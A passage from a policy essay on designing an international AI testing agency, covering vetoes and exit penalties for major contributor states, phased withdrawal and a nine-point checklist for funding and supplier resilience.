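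As a compromise, Daßler and colleagues suggest giving major powers institutional privileges, such as special vetoes or senior posts, and attaching special penalties to their exit. They worry that the United States and other declining powers are losing influence in organizations they helped create, and so have more reason to use exit as leverage. The proposal fits their model, since the privileges limit what the majority can do and the penalties discourage departure, but they don't test whether it works.

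An AI agency could give large contributors guaranteed board seats, a veto over new functions, or a veto over budget increases above a set rate. These privileges would protect them from the agency growing into something they had never agreed to. They should have no veto over which models the agency tests or what it publishes, because other members would have little reason to trust its results if they did. Giving large contributors senior posts is also risky if the officials who hold them can edit or delay test reports.

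The penalty also has to hurt the government in question. Curl suggests that an AI body could suspend members' access to its evaluations and emergency help when they don't pay. This might work well against a country with no testers of its own, but a government with a large institute would lose much less. Losing a deposit and a permanent board seat would probably matter more to it.

Another way to ease the conflict is to let a state's membership end before its contributions do. The insurance that Daßler and colleagues describe protects a state from future decisions, and the state can have that protection without withdrawing its testers immediately. An agency could let a departing member opt out of new decisions as soon as it gives notice, while its dues and its institute's work continue for an agreed period. The government would still be free to leave, but its threat to leave would do less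 damage. Some governments will resist the idea for that reason, and their response in negotiations will show how much they value the threat.

If a powerful state rejects even these terms, the others could offer it a larger say over the budget or a shorter wait before leaving. They should be much more reluctant to give up the core team or the second supplier, because the agency could then lose most of its testing if that state left. It might be better to start without that state, keep a seat open for it, and test the models available without its help.

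### A checklist for the designer

1. List every function, who supplies it and how long a replacement would take.
2. Pay for the core functions from dues, including a small testing team.
3. Limit each government's share of the dues and of every programme.
4. Build a reserve that covers the largest payer for as long as replacing it would take.
5. Accept earmarked gifts only for broad purposes, with full overheads and some core funding attached.
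6. Give each lent institute its own agreement, with a notice period that matches its replacement time and a permanent right to keep its tools.
7. Find a second supplier for each important test and have it run the test every year.
8. Offer large contributors privileges over budgets and new functions, never over test results.
9. Once a year, rehearse the loss of the largest payer and the largest institute in the same month.
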